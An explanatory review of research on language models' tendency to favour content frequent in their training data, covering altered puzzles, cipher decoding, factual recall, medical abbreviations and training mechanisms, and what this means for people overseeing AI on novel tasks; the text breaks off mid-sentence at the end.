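# The pull toward frequent training examples, and what it means for overseeing AI on novel tasks

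## What is the pull toward frequent training examples?

The pull toward frequent training examples is the tendency of a language model to do better on content that was common in its training data, and to fall back on that content even when the task calls for something else. An invented example uses an old puzzle in which a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only the farmer and one of the three. The wolf will eat the goat, and the goat will eat the cabbage, if the farmer leaves them alone together. The solution takes seven crossings. If the puzzle is changed so that the boat has room for everything, one crossing is enough, but a model subject to the pull would still give the seven-crossing solution.

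Language models acquire their abilities in two main phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, across a huge body of text. OLMo 3, an open model, learned from 5.9 trillion tokens of web and academic text, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant, using demonstrations of good answers, preferences from people or other models, and problems with answers that a program can check. Pretraining was much the longer phase in the models of 2023, so *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) analysed only that phase. It argued that a system built to predict likely text will keep favouring likely text when people use it for other things. The paper claimed only that models find rare tasks harder than common ones, not that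 they cannot do them.

### Three phenomena

Discussions of the pull often run together three findings that have different consequences.

One form of the pull is a gap in accuracy. Models get more answers right on common content than on rare content of equal difficulty. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32. This is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which appears all over the internet, and GPT-4 gave the correct answer, 622.4. When they asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. The second calculation is no harder and has no famous wrong answer that the model might give instead, but the model saw calculations like it less often in training.

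In the river puzzle, by contrast, a familiar answer displaces the right one. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) is named for this failure, in which a model confidently repeats a remembered solution that no longer fits. The failure need not come from a lack of ability. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) slightly edits well-known puzzles so that the answer is obvious. One of the originals has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the puzzle is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't with these numbers, but they can with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

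The researchers then moved 64 of the altered puzzles into new settings, for example by replacing chameleons with football fans, but kept the logic the same. All nine models in this comparison did better on the disguised version than on the one that resembled the famous puzzle, so at least part of the failure came from the resemblance. GPT-4o improved from 33% to 52%, and o3, a stronger reasoning model, from 75% to 80%.

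Models can also give a common answer too often when many answers would be correct. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name a tree in one word, and 95% of the answers were "oak". In an older survey of American undergraduates, 31% gave oak as their first answer. Each "oak" is correct on its own, so the fault appears only across many answers, for instance when someone consults several models hoping for different ideas.

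Frequency only partly explains this last case. The models usually chose "carrot" as their vegetable, although "potato" is more common in text. Their favourite word was the most frequent candidate in only 14 of 96 categories. The models converge on something closer to the typical answer than to the most frequent word. Models also don't always converge. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes small models fitted to samples of an artificial language. Most had fewer effective choices than the language, but in one set-up the models fitted to the smallest samples had more.

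Rewording a question can help when a familiar answer is in the way, but it does little for a fact that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Memorization can also help a model on one question and hurt it on a similar one. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) paired 30 popular riddles with near-copies that contain no trick, and tested nine models on both with extended reasoning switched off. Stronger memorization of a riddle was associated with higher odds of solving that riddle (odds ratio 1.43) and lower odds of solving its near-copy (0.76). On a test of only the original riddles, memorization would have looked like skill.

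### Kinds of frequency

"Frequent" has several meanings in this research, and the counts do not always agree.

Word frequency is how often a word or number occurs in the training data. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted whole numbers in the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection, and compared the counts with how well GPT-J, an early open model trained on it, could multiply. Co-occurrence frequency is how often two items appear close together, which in that study meant within five words. For 23 × 18 = 414, one can count 23 alone, 23 with 18, or 23 with 414. "Rare" is relative here, since even the rarer numbers in the study occurred millions of times. Even so, multiplication accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between 23 and 24.

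Fact frequency is how often the training data state a fact. Nobody can count this directly at scale, so researchers use a proxy. For the question of where Dante was born, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To test the proxy, they checked one such document by hand for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and a further 27% contained something relevant. The proxy is rough, but it is good enough to show trends over thousands of questions. It also needs care because a model can learn that two names go together without learning the fact in a form it can use in reasoning, as Zhang (2024) explains in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*.

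Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined how models encode relations such as that between a country and its largest city. For some relations, a single linear rule maps the model's internal representation of any country to the right city. How well such a rule worked correlated more strongly with how often the two names occurred together in the pretraining data (0.82) than with how often either name occurred on its own (0.66 for the first and 0.59 for the second).

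It also matters which text is used to count how often a fact appears. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the model correctly recalled some facts in languages such as Catalan even though they were rare in those languages, mostly because the same facts were common in English.

Task frequency is how often text illustrates a kind of task. People in online forums hide spoilers with a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. By the estimate of McCoy and colleagues, this cipher is about 60 times as common on the internet as the same cipher with a shift of two places, which is no more complex. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) turns task frequency into a quantity, for a simplified model of learning. Let π be the frequency of a task and λ the strength of one feature of it, meaning a pattern that helps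 to solve the task. The utility of the feature is the product:

utility = π × λ

A model with room for N features learns the N with the highest utility. It can therefore learn one strong feature for a rare task ahead of weak features for a common task. Learning a rare task that depends on many weak features takes a larger model.

All these counts require access to the training data, which most leading companies keep private. Kandpal and colleagues had to estimate the counts for GPT-3 by scaling up counts from a public collection. The strongest evidence about frequency therefore comes from open models, which are usually smaller than the ones most people use.

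### Memorization, generalization and composition

A model that names Florence as Dante's birthplace may be repeating a sentence that appeared many times in its training data. Memorization, in the broad sense, means producing an answer by recalling a training item or a close copy of it. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) notes that the best-known technical definition covers only word-for-word reproduction. Generalization means applying a pattern from the training data to an input that was not there, such as converting a temperature that no web page mentions. Composition is a demanding form of generalization that combines learned facts or procedures into a result that no single training item contains. For example, to say whether Dante's birthplace lies north of Cervantes's, a model has to combine two facts about writers with two facts about cities, and probably no page has made that comparison.

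*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) treats memorizing and generalizing as a matter of degree, with both nearly always present in models and in natural language. Even memorization is often less literal than the word suggests. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that models can assemble a memory from many partly overlapping passages. It also reports that factual questions depend most on memorization, while translation and reasoning involve more generalization.

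Memorization and generalization also share parts of the network. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traced which parts were active in models that had memorized some wrong training answers. The parts responsible for generalizing appeared to lie inside the larger set responsible for memorizing, so memorization seems to build on general abilities the model had already learned. Trying to remove memorization could therefore damage reasoning as well.

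Experimenters can cleanly separate learning a language's rules from memorizing examples when they write the language themselves. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) does this with an artificial grammar. The score, in bits, starts at 0 for a model that has learned nothing and falls as the model gets better at predicting sequences. A model that has learned the complete grammar scores −14.51. If the scores for training sequences and unseen sequences fall together toward that figure, the model is learning the grammar. If the score for training sequences drops below it, the model must also have memorized which sequences occurred in training. Ordinary text has no such baseline because nobody can write down its complete grammar, so it is more open to dispute whether a given answer came from memory.

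### When the common answer is a good bet

Favoring what is common usually makes sense, because most questions are ordinary. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that the 2,500 most common words in one large training collection make up about three quarters of the text in several widely used tests. People have this preference too. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, familiar answers were easier for both humans and recent models.

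Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection to their result that looking for a trick is rational statistical inference if nearly every text in the form of a riddle has a trick answer. They reply that, whatever the behavior is called, the models still failed to check whether the particular question contained a trick.

Invented numbers show how both sides can have a point. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 river-crossing questions are the original puzzle and one has the larger boat. A model that always answers "seven crossings" is right 99.9% of the time, but wrong every time the boat is larger. The familiar answer is a strong starting guess, and the error is keeping it when the wording of the question clearly calls for a different one. The objection is stronger when the wording is ambiguous. Someone who types a famous puzzle with a word missing probably wants the famous puzzle, and one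 odd digit may be a typo. A good answer in such a case would mention the discrepancy.

### Two senses of "novel"

A task can be novel because it is unlike the training data, or because nobody knows the answer. Many tasks are novel in only one of these ways. The puzzle with the larger boat differs from the training data in the one detail that matters, but anyone can check the answer. A small unproved statement in mathematics has no known answer, but it may be provable with a technique already used in a hundred published proofs. An answer that nobody knew beforehand can still be checked, since a reader can go through a new proof line by line.

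People who oversee unprecedented work usually face both kinds of novelty. The task has no close counterpart in the training data, so the model has had little practice at it and may give an answer that fits a similar, better-known problem instead. The overseers also have no answer key. Researchers could detect the pull in the experiments with altered puzzles and riddles because they had set the right answers in advance, which overseers of unprecedented work cannot do.

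If there is no independent check either, the overseer has to judge whether the answer is plausible. This is a weak defence against this error, because an answer borrowed from familiar work tends to look plausible to people who know that work. Consulting a second or third model may help less than it seems to. Parikh concludes that a person who consults three assistants is drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution. The evidence comes from one-word answers, which are very different from research, but it is a reason not to count agreement between models as independent confirmation.

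## How closely do accuracy and outputs follow frequency in the training data?

### Arithmetic and the performance gap

Someone who has learned to multiply can handle 23 about as well as 24. Razeghi and colleagues used this expectation to test GPT-J, whose accuracy on those two numbers differed so widely. They expressed the difference between common and rare numbers in a single figure, the performance gap:

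performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

For multiplication, the accuracy gap is the model's average accuracy on the tenth of first numbers that occur most often in the training text, minus its average accuracy on the tenth that occur least often. The accuracy for a first number such as 23 is the share of correct answers the model gives to 23 × 1, 23 × 2 and so on up to 23 × 50.

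With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J multiplied correctly 35.9% of the time, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most common numbers than on the rarest. Accuracy must have been at least 77.6% on the most common numbers and at most 22.4% on the rarest, so the overall average describes neither group well.

GPT-J answered 88.2% of addition questions correctly, with a gap of 16.8 points between common and rare numbers. The gap disappeared for converting decades into years, which only requires putting a zero after the number. GPT-J scored 99.6% on that task with eight examples in the prompt. The researchers thought the model had probably learned the general rule, but acknowledged that they might have counted the wrong terms. On most other tasks, extra examples widened the gap because they helped most with the common numbers. For converting minutes to seconds, going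 from two examples to 16 raised accuracy from 25.5% to 58.4% and widened the gap from 62.5 to 82.7 points.

GPT-J was a finished model, so nobody could tell from it when in training the gap appears. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released models in eight sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order, with 154 saved stages of each, so they could count exactly what a model had processed by any point. They tested multiplication, addition and trivia questions. Accuracy began to follow frequency only after 65,000 training steps, 45% of the way through, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The gap in multiplication widened as training continued.

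A small gap means little without the average accuracy, because a model has no gap if it gets everything wrong, or if it gets everything right, as with the decades. The smallest models rarely got a sum right, even with 16 examples in the prompt, so their small gaps don't show that bigger and better-trained models depend more on frequency.

### The cipher experiments

In these studies, the rare or common item was usually part of the question. McCoy and colleagues instead varied how likely the correct answer was as a piece of English. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The likelihood of the message should make no difference, because the decoding procedure is the same for every letter. The researchers started with 100 ordinary sentences and made two less likely versions of each.

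| Likelihood of the answer | How the researchers produced it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Took a sentence from a news site | Are they now building a bridge of their own? |
| Medium | Replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical words of the same length | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? |
| Low | Shuffled the medium-likelihood sentence, except for its first and last words | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? |

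GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the high-likelihood sentences and 13% of the low-likelihood ones.

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, extended the tests to five models. Varying the likelihood of the answer in five tasks clearly affected accuracy for almost every combination of model and task. One of the two exceptions was Gemini 1.0 on the decoding task, where it could not decode any of the messages. When asked to reverse a list of words, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the correct answer was a likely sentence and 53% of the time if it was not.

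The researchers changed one word of a likely sentence to make it improbable but still grammatical, then encoded the sentence in the cipher. One such message said that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 decoded it as "were changed for security reasons". On messages of this kind, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the likelier sentence more often than the correct one, decoding most of the message but replacing the word that did not fit.

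McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, a theorem about weighing evidence against prior expectation. Applied to the cipher, it reads:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded letters, and the second measures how likely the answer is as ordinary text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor would be zero for every sentence but one, so the second would make no difference. A model's estimates are less exact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coded letters favour "chanted" over "changed" by 3 to 1, while ordinary text favours "changed" in that position by 20 to 1. The product then favours "changed" by 20 to 3, even though the model has read the letters mostly correctly. The researchers claim only that training gives models a problem of this form, not that models carry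 out this calculation.

If the account is right, the pull should be strongest where a model's working is most uncertain, such as on a type of task that is rare in its training data. The researchers therefore tested messages encoded with each of the 25 possible shifts of the alphabet. Shifts of 13, 1 and 3 are the most common in a large collection of web text. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with these three shifts and fewer than 3% with any other.

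A shift of 13 has an advantage unrelated to frequency. The alphabet has 26 letters, so a model that moves 13 places in the wrong direction still arrives at the right letter. But this cannot explain the good results for shifts of one and three, or why GPT-4 did so much worse with a shift of two than with a shift of three. Claude 3 handled some rare shifts well, so it may have learned a more general method, but it also showed a peak at 13.

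The likelihood of the question mattered much less than the likelihood of the answer, and on most tasks it had little or no effect. The main exception was giving a public figure's birthday, where all the models did far better with well-known names. A model cannot work out a birthday from a name the way it can decode an unfamiliar message using a cipher it has learned.

### What changed with a reasoning model

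All these tests used a plain request for the answer, with no encouragement to work step by step. This allows a fair comparison between likely and unlikely answers, but it makes the scores lower than they could be. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Its worst result was close to GPT-4's best, but the gap between likely and unlikely answers was 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

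Task frequency, by contrast, had almost no effect at first. On five kinds of task, o1 did about as well on a rare version as on a common one. For instance, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words about as well as from the first letters. Many of these scores were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 sorted the words into alphabetical order much better than into reverse alphabetical order. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 equally well when the message was a likely sentence, but did worse with 12, the rarer shift, when the message was an unlikely one.

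The rare version of a task could also take more reasoning with almost no loss of accuracy. OpenAI did not reveal o1's reasoning but did report its length. On all four tasks where the researchers checked, o1 tended to reason for longer when the correct answer was an unlikely sentence. It formed 100% of ordinary acronyms and 99.9% of second-letter acronyms correctly, but used far more tokens on the second-letter ones. On three other tasks, the rare version took no longer than the common one. Someone who sees only the final answers will miss any such difference in reasoning length.

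These results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so the percentages don't indicate the error rates of the far more capable models of late 2026. The pattern in o1's results is more likely to carry over than the numbers. Its advantage on common tasks disappeared when the tasks were easy for it, and returned when the researchers made the same tasks harder. A new model could therefore pass a test easily and still be pulled toward frequent training examples.

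### Facts and medical shorthand

Factual questions resemble the birthday task, since a model usually cannot derive the answer from the question. Liu and colleagues tested the open model OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents that mention both its parts. The logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. On a logarithmic scale, 10 to 100 documents is the same step as 100 to 1,000. The correlation was weak after 10,000 training steps but had reached 0.95 after 30,000.

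This high correlation describes the general trend, but single facts are much harder to predict. For each language, Liu and colleagues also tried a rule that predicts a correct answer whenever the count reaches a threshold. In English the best threshold was 108 documents, and the rule was right for 82% of the facts. But the model answered roughly 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done almost as well. In Spanish the rule was right only 60% of the time. The researchers suspect that English helps most with languages that share its alphabet.

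Rarity in the training data has practical consequences for medical shorthand. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, asked models to spell out abbreviations from hospital notes. It is difficult to count how often an abbreviation appears with its medical meaning, because many abbreviations have several meanings. "CA", for example, can mean cancer or California. The researchers sampled up to 500 documents that contained both an abbreviation and its medical meaning, had GPT-4o judge how many used the abbreviation in that sense, and scaled the total count by that proportion. The corrected counts had a correlation with accuracy of 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for the raw counts.

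Terms that are common in hospitals can be very rare on the web. Doctors write "AVSS" for "afebrile, vital signs stable" (no fever, with a steady pulse and blood pressure). The abbreviation appears 10,766 times in one collection of discharge notes, but only an estimated 12 documents in Dolma, the public dataset used to train OLMo, make its meaning clear. Of the models tested on it, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it right. Across 100 abbreviations, the correlation between frequency in the notes and frequency in Dolma was only 0.15, too weak to distinguish from chance. A doctor's sense of which terms are routine is therefore a poor guide to which ones a model will get right.

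A larger model can make up for some of this rarity. Among four versions of LLaMA trained on the same dataset, the largest, with 65 billion parameters, spelled out 71% of the abbreviations in the newer of the two tests, compared with 54% for the smallest. The larger versions did reasonably well even on terms with few training examples, so the number of examples a model needs to learn a fact depends partly on the model's size.

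### Inside the model

Frequency also affects how models store facts. The linear rules that Merullo and colleagues looked for formed reliably once the paired names had occurred together often enough. To test the rule linking musicians to their instruments, for example, the researchers used it to edit the model's internal representation of Miles Davis so that the model would name the guitar as his instrument instead of the trumpet. They called a rule nearly perfect if more than 90% of such edits worked. Rules reached this level when their pairs had occurred together, on average, about 1,000 times in the larger OLMo model, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in a smaller OLMo. It made no difference whether the pairs reached that count early or late in training.

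A model can still get answers right below the threshold. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and the edits worked just 44% of the time. Yet with a few examples in the prompt, the larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of the stars. The researchers do not know how it does this. The threshold marks where one simple form of storage becomes reliable, and a model can acquire a fact at lower frequencies.

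Merullo and colleagues also used the quality of the rules to estimate how often names occurred in the training data, which could be useful where a company publishes a model but not its training text. They fitted a statistical model to OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. The estimate was within a factor of ten for 65% of the names, compared with 42% when they used only the language model's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to the right answers. Some estimates were far off. For the constellation Boötes, the estimate was almost a million occurrences, while the true figure was 2,817. The method barely worked for pairs of names, whose frequency is the better guide to factual recall.

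### What models produce when many answers would do

Accuracy is the wrong measure when a question has many acceptable answers. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) examined such a case by having OLMo-7B complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures is probably wearing or probably likes to eat. They collected 300 completions per culture on each topic and traced the clothing and food in them to the training data.

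An item counted as memorized for a culture if an unusually large share of the documents mentioning it were closely connected with that culture, as with miso soup and Japan. Generic items, such as jeans, shirts and chicken, were those the model named for at least half of the cultures but that had no strong tie to any of them. They made up 11% of the different clothes the model named but 91% of its answers about clothing. For food, the figures were 4% and 79%. Memorized items made up less than 1% of the clothing answers and about 4% of the food answers.

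The model tended to memorize more items for cultures that more documents mentioned, with a correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. It had memorized clothing for only 45 of the 110 cultures. Nearly all the generic clothes appeared in the training data at least 1,000 times as often as the memorized ones. The model also attributed items from well-documented cultures to people from other cultures, such as a kimono to a Korean neighbour.

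A generic answer can be reasonable, since the prompt asked what was probable and most people in most countries probably are wearing a shirt. The kimono is a clearer mistake. So is the model's lack of any specific knowledge about the clothes of more than half of the cultures, which a user would notice when asking for something distinctive. The study covers one model, whose training data the researchers could search.

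Jia and colleagues also tested models on 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, and estimated how many training documents supported each. How readily models repeated a claim depended more on the share of supporting documents, among those that took a side, than on their number. In Dolma, about 46,000 documents supported the claim that vaccines cause autism, but they were only 31% of the documents that took a side. Only about 330 supported magnet therapy for arthritis, but they were 66%. None of the three models with searchable training data denied the claim about magnets. Twelve claims are thin evidence, but they suggest that models are less likely to repeat a common falsehood if the training data also contain frequent rebuttals.

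### Where frequency hardly matters

The clearest evidence that accuracy does not always depend on frequency comes from grammar. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu, Sie and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-2 and two other early models on pairs of sentences such as "The cat walks" and "The cat walk". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The researchers ran ten kinds of test on each of several hundred nouns, with 500 sampled sentences for each. A noun's frequency explained no more than 0.1% of the variation in the results. The models did no worse on nouns that occurred about 100 times in the training text than on nouns that occurred a million times.

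Some nouns were still harder than others, however, and the models tended to do poorly on the same ones, so something in ordinary text other than their rarity makes them harder. Yu and colleagues also showed that a model can learn the grammar of an invented noun, "wug", from a handful of sentences, and if a few examples are enough, thousands more will add little.

Six years later, White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, ran a broader test on newer models, including Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1. They took 67 types of grammatical contrast from an existing test and generated 1,000 sentence pairs of each type at three levels of word frequency. The rarest words occur less than about once in six million words of English. The models assigned lower probabilities to all sentences with rare words, but they still gave the grammatical sentence in each pair the higher probability almost as often. Accuracy fell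 by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the most common words to the rarest in the seven models that had only gone through pretraining.

These averages are small, but the differences between types of contrast are larger. With rare words, the models did as well as before or slightly better on word forms, such as the choice between "this" and "these". Their accuracy fell most where the contrast depends on knowing a particular word. "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" is grammatical, but replacing "lugged" with "lolled" makes it ungrammatical, because nobody can loll another person. A model can only tell the two apart if it has learned how each verb is used. Similarly, the grammar of some sentences depends on knowing that a "bhikkhuni", a Buddhist nun, is a woman.

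This division fits most of the results on accuracy. Frequency matters a great deal for what a model has to learn item by item, such as birthdays, abbreviations and how individual verbs are used, but it matters little once the model has a rule that covers every item, as with plural endings or turning decades into years. Arithmetic and ciphers fit less neatly. A general rule exists for both, but GPT-J and GPT-4 had apparently learned it only in part, so they did best where practice or a plausible answer could make up for what they hadn't learned.

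### Why correlation is not enough

Most of these findings are correlations, and Razeghi and colleagues explicitly make no causal claim. Rare items may simply be harder. Small numbers, for example, are both common in text and easy to multiply. Comparing 23 with 24 reduces this problem because the two are almost the same size, but it does not remove it, because 24 splits into small factors and 23 does not.

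When McCoy and colleagues asked five models to count the words in a list, longer lists were harder, but accuracy jumped at round numbers such as 30, which are common in text. The frequency of the correct number predicted accuracy better than its size did for every model except Llama 3. GPT-4's accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with frequency and 0.70 with size, and Claude 3's had correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

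Counting errors are another problem. The corrected counts of medical abbreviations predicted accuracy better than raw ones, so studies that rely on raw counts may understate the effect of frequency. Jia and colleagues also found many duplicated and low-quality documents, which add to a count but probably teach a model little. Other things vary with frequency too. A famous fact appears in more contexts and clearer wording than an obscure one, and is more likely to appear again in post-training.

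A controlled test would vary the frequency of the items while keeping their difficulty constant. The cipher experiments come close, since the decoding procedure stays the same and the substituted words match the originals in length. FreqBLiMP does something similar by keeping the grammatical contrast and changing the words around it. Both need a task that models sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong. However, neither uses the training data itself. White and Arase took their word frequencies from a general list, and McCoy and colleagues used GPT-2, an older model, to measure how likely their sentences were.

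Researchers have to change the training data and keep everything else the same to show that frequency in training is itself the cause. Biderman and colleagues did this by rerunning the last 7% of training for four of their models, using the same text in the same order but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. They then tested which pronouns the models matched with which occupations. The change made all four models choose stereotyped pronouns less often than the originals did, and the largest went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite.

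Further training on specialist text is a less controlled version of the same experiment. MeLLaMA, a medical model built on LLaMA 2, spelled out 84% of the hospital abbreviations, compared with 61% for LLaMA 2, and did well on those that are rare online. Its extra training included hospital notes, which should help if exposure is the cause. But the test abbreviations came from the same collection of notes, and the model may have learned much else from those notes.

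Even the pronoun experiment does not isolate the effect of overall frequency. Replacing "he" with "she" throughout makes "she" more common, but it also makes "she" appear more often near "engineer" or "surgeon", so it is unclear which change mattered. The experiment also measures a bias, where no answer is correct, rather than the ability to carry out a task. Training runs that inject a known number of examples of a rare task test that ability more directly.

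## Why does training produce the pull?

Training can favour common content when a model learns, when it interprets a prompt, and when post-training rewards some answers more than others.

### The argument from next-word prediction

In pretraining, a model receives a passage of text and gives every possible next token a probability. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The error on a single token, called the loss, is:

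loss = −log P(actual next token | preceding text)

Training lowers the average loss over the corpus. A passage that occurs 1,000 times counts 1,000 times as much toward that average as a passage that occurs once, so a model with limited capacity reduces the loss most by predicting common text well.

Suppose that 98% of the training passages that open with a farmer, a wolf, a goat and a cabbage go on to give the seven-crossing solution. Given only the opening, the best prediction assigns that solution a probability of 98%. A perfect predictor would lower that probability if the passage included the detail that the boat holds everything, because passages with that detail end differently. But if the corpus contains hardly any such passages, a model that ignores the size of the boat will have only a slightly higher training loss than one that takes it into account.

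McCoy and colleagues compare the result with human back pain. The mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs, so walking upright strains the spine in ways that only make sense given that history. They used the same kind of reasoning to predict the effects of task frequency and answer likelihood that their experiments then found. The argument predicts where errors will occur, but it does not explain how training produces them.

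### Which features a model has room for

*Why Larger Models Learn More* proposes that a network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is task frequency times feature strength. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and the j-th feature in each task has strength 1/j² (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on).

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first feature | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |
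| 2 | Common task, second feature | 0.95 × 1/4 ≈ 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third feature | 0.95 × 1/9 ≈ 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth feature | 0.95 × 1/16 ≈ 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first feature | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth feature | 0.95 × 1/25 = 0.038 |

A network of width 4 uses all its capacity on the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. It could have learned the rare task, because four features would remove about 87% of the error on it if it were the only task in the data. More data of the same kind does not help, because the proportions of the tasks stay the same. In the paper's simulations, which mixed 32 tasks, training for up to ten times as long brought no further improvement.

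A network of width 5 learns the rare task's first feature, which removes about 61% of the error on that task. The second feature has a utility of 0.0125 and ranks tenth, so the network would have to be twice as wide to learn it. Changing the data can take fewer resources than widening the network. If the rare task made up 6% of the data instead of 5%, its first feature would move to fourth place, and a network of width 4 would learn it.

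### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The ranking describes where training ends up, and the paper explains how it gets there by looking at individual training steps. Each step takes a batch of text and moves the parameters in the direction that most reduces the loss on that batch, given by the gradient. When a batch contains a rare task, the step moves some parameters towards solving it. The next batches may contain only common tasks, and in a small network their gradients move the same parameters away again. By the time the rare task returns, the network has lost what it gained. This conflict is called gradient interference.

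The pull is weaker in a larger network because a common task changes the parameters only while the network still makes errors on that task. A larger network has enough capacity to learn the common tasks well, and once it does, their gradients become small. It then retains what it learned from one rare example until the next arrives, so the gains add up.

If this account is right, the spacing of rare examples should matter as well as their number. The researchers tested this in the simulations by withholding a rare task for a while and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. The longer the gap, the less the networks had learned about the task by the end of training, and this effect was much stronger in narrow networks.

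### Adding a new task to the training data

The researchers then trained real language models, versions of OLMo with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two tasks that were unlikely to occur naturally in this text. Each example had two tokens from a set of 100 and a third token that gave the answer. In one task, the answer depended on a hidden ordering of the 100 tokens. The other task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers kept half of them out of training to test whether a model had learned the rule or only memorized examples.

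The frequency of the inserted task ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks at low frequencies, and they also did well on held-out examples. Spacing mattered here too. Models that received 100 examples every 100 batches learned the ordering task less well than models that received one example per batch, although the total was the same.

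These runs provide causal evidence, which the correlations could not. Runs with the same model differed only in how often the inserted task appeared, not in how difficult it was, so frequency must have caused the difference in learning. The gradients also fitted the explanation. In the model with 1 billion parameters, updates from ordinary text were almost unrelated to the direction that would improve the ordering task. In the model with 20 million parameters, the two often overlapped by chance, so ordinary text kept disturbing what the model had learned about the task.

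The largest of these models is still far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers did not test models trained for much longer than usual. The theory implies that a larger model can learn rarer tasks, not that frequency stops mattering at some size. A task that never appears in training has a utility of zero, however large the model is.

The theory also assumes that no two tasks share a feature. Real tasks often do, as when long division uses subtraction, so a model may learn much of a rare task from common ones. The theory cannot predict how much this can help a model on a task it has never seen.

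### When the familiar reading wins

A model may have learned everything that a question requires and still give the answer to a more familiar question. The explanation that McCoy and colleagues gave for the cipher errors applies here too. In its odds form, Bayes' rule reads:

odds after reading the prompt = odds beforehand × strength of the evidence in the prompt

Suppose a puzzle about a farmer and a river is 50 times as likely to be the familiar version as an altered one. The prompt then mentions a larger boat, which the model treats as 10-to-1 evidence for the altered version. The odds are still 50/10, or 5 to 1, for the familiar version.

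The error comes from giving the wording too little weight, not from the rule itself. A clear statement that the boat holds everything should count for far more than 10 to 1. At 1,000 to 1, the odds would favor the altered version by 20 to 1. Strong prior odds make that mistake more serious, because it then takes more evidence to change the model's answer.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) build a formal model on this idea. They suppose that a language model first picks out a striking feature of the prompt, called a key, and then retrieves a task that goes with it. Their main example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. If the key is the distance, the model retrieves the task of choosing a way to travel, and the usual answer at 50 metres is to walk. The car wash is another possible key, which leads to the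 task of getting the car there, so the answer is to drive.

How often each pair of key and task occurred in pretraining determines its prior probability π. The researchers call the more frequent pair the shortcut when it leads to the wrong answer. Their theorem compares the probabilities of the two answers:

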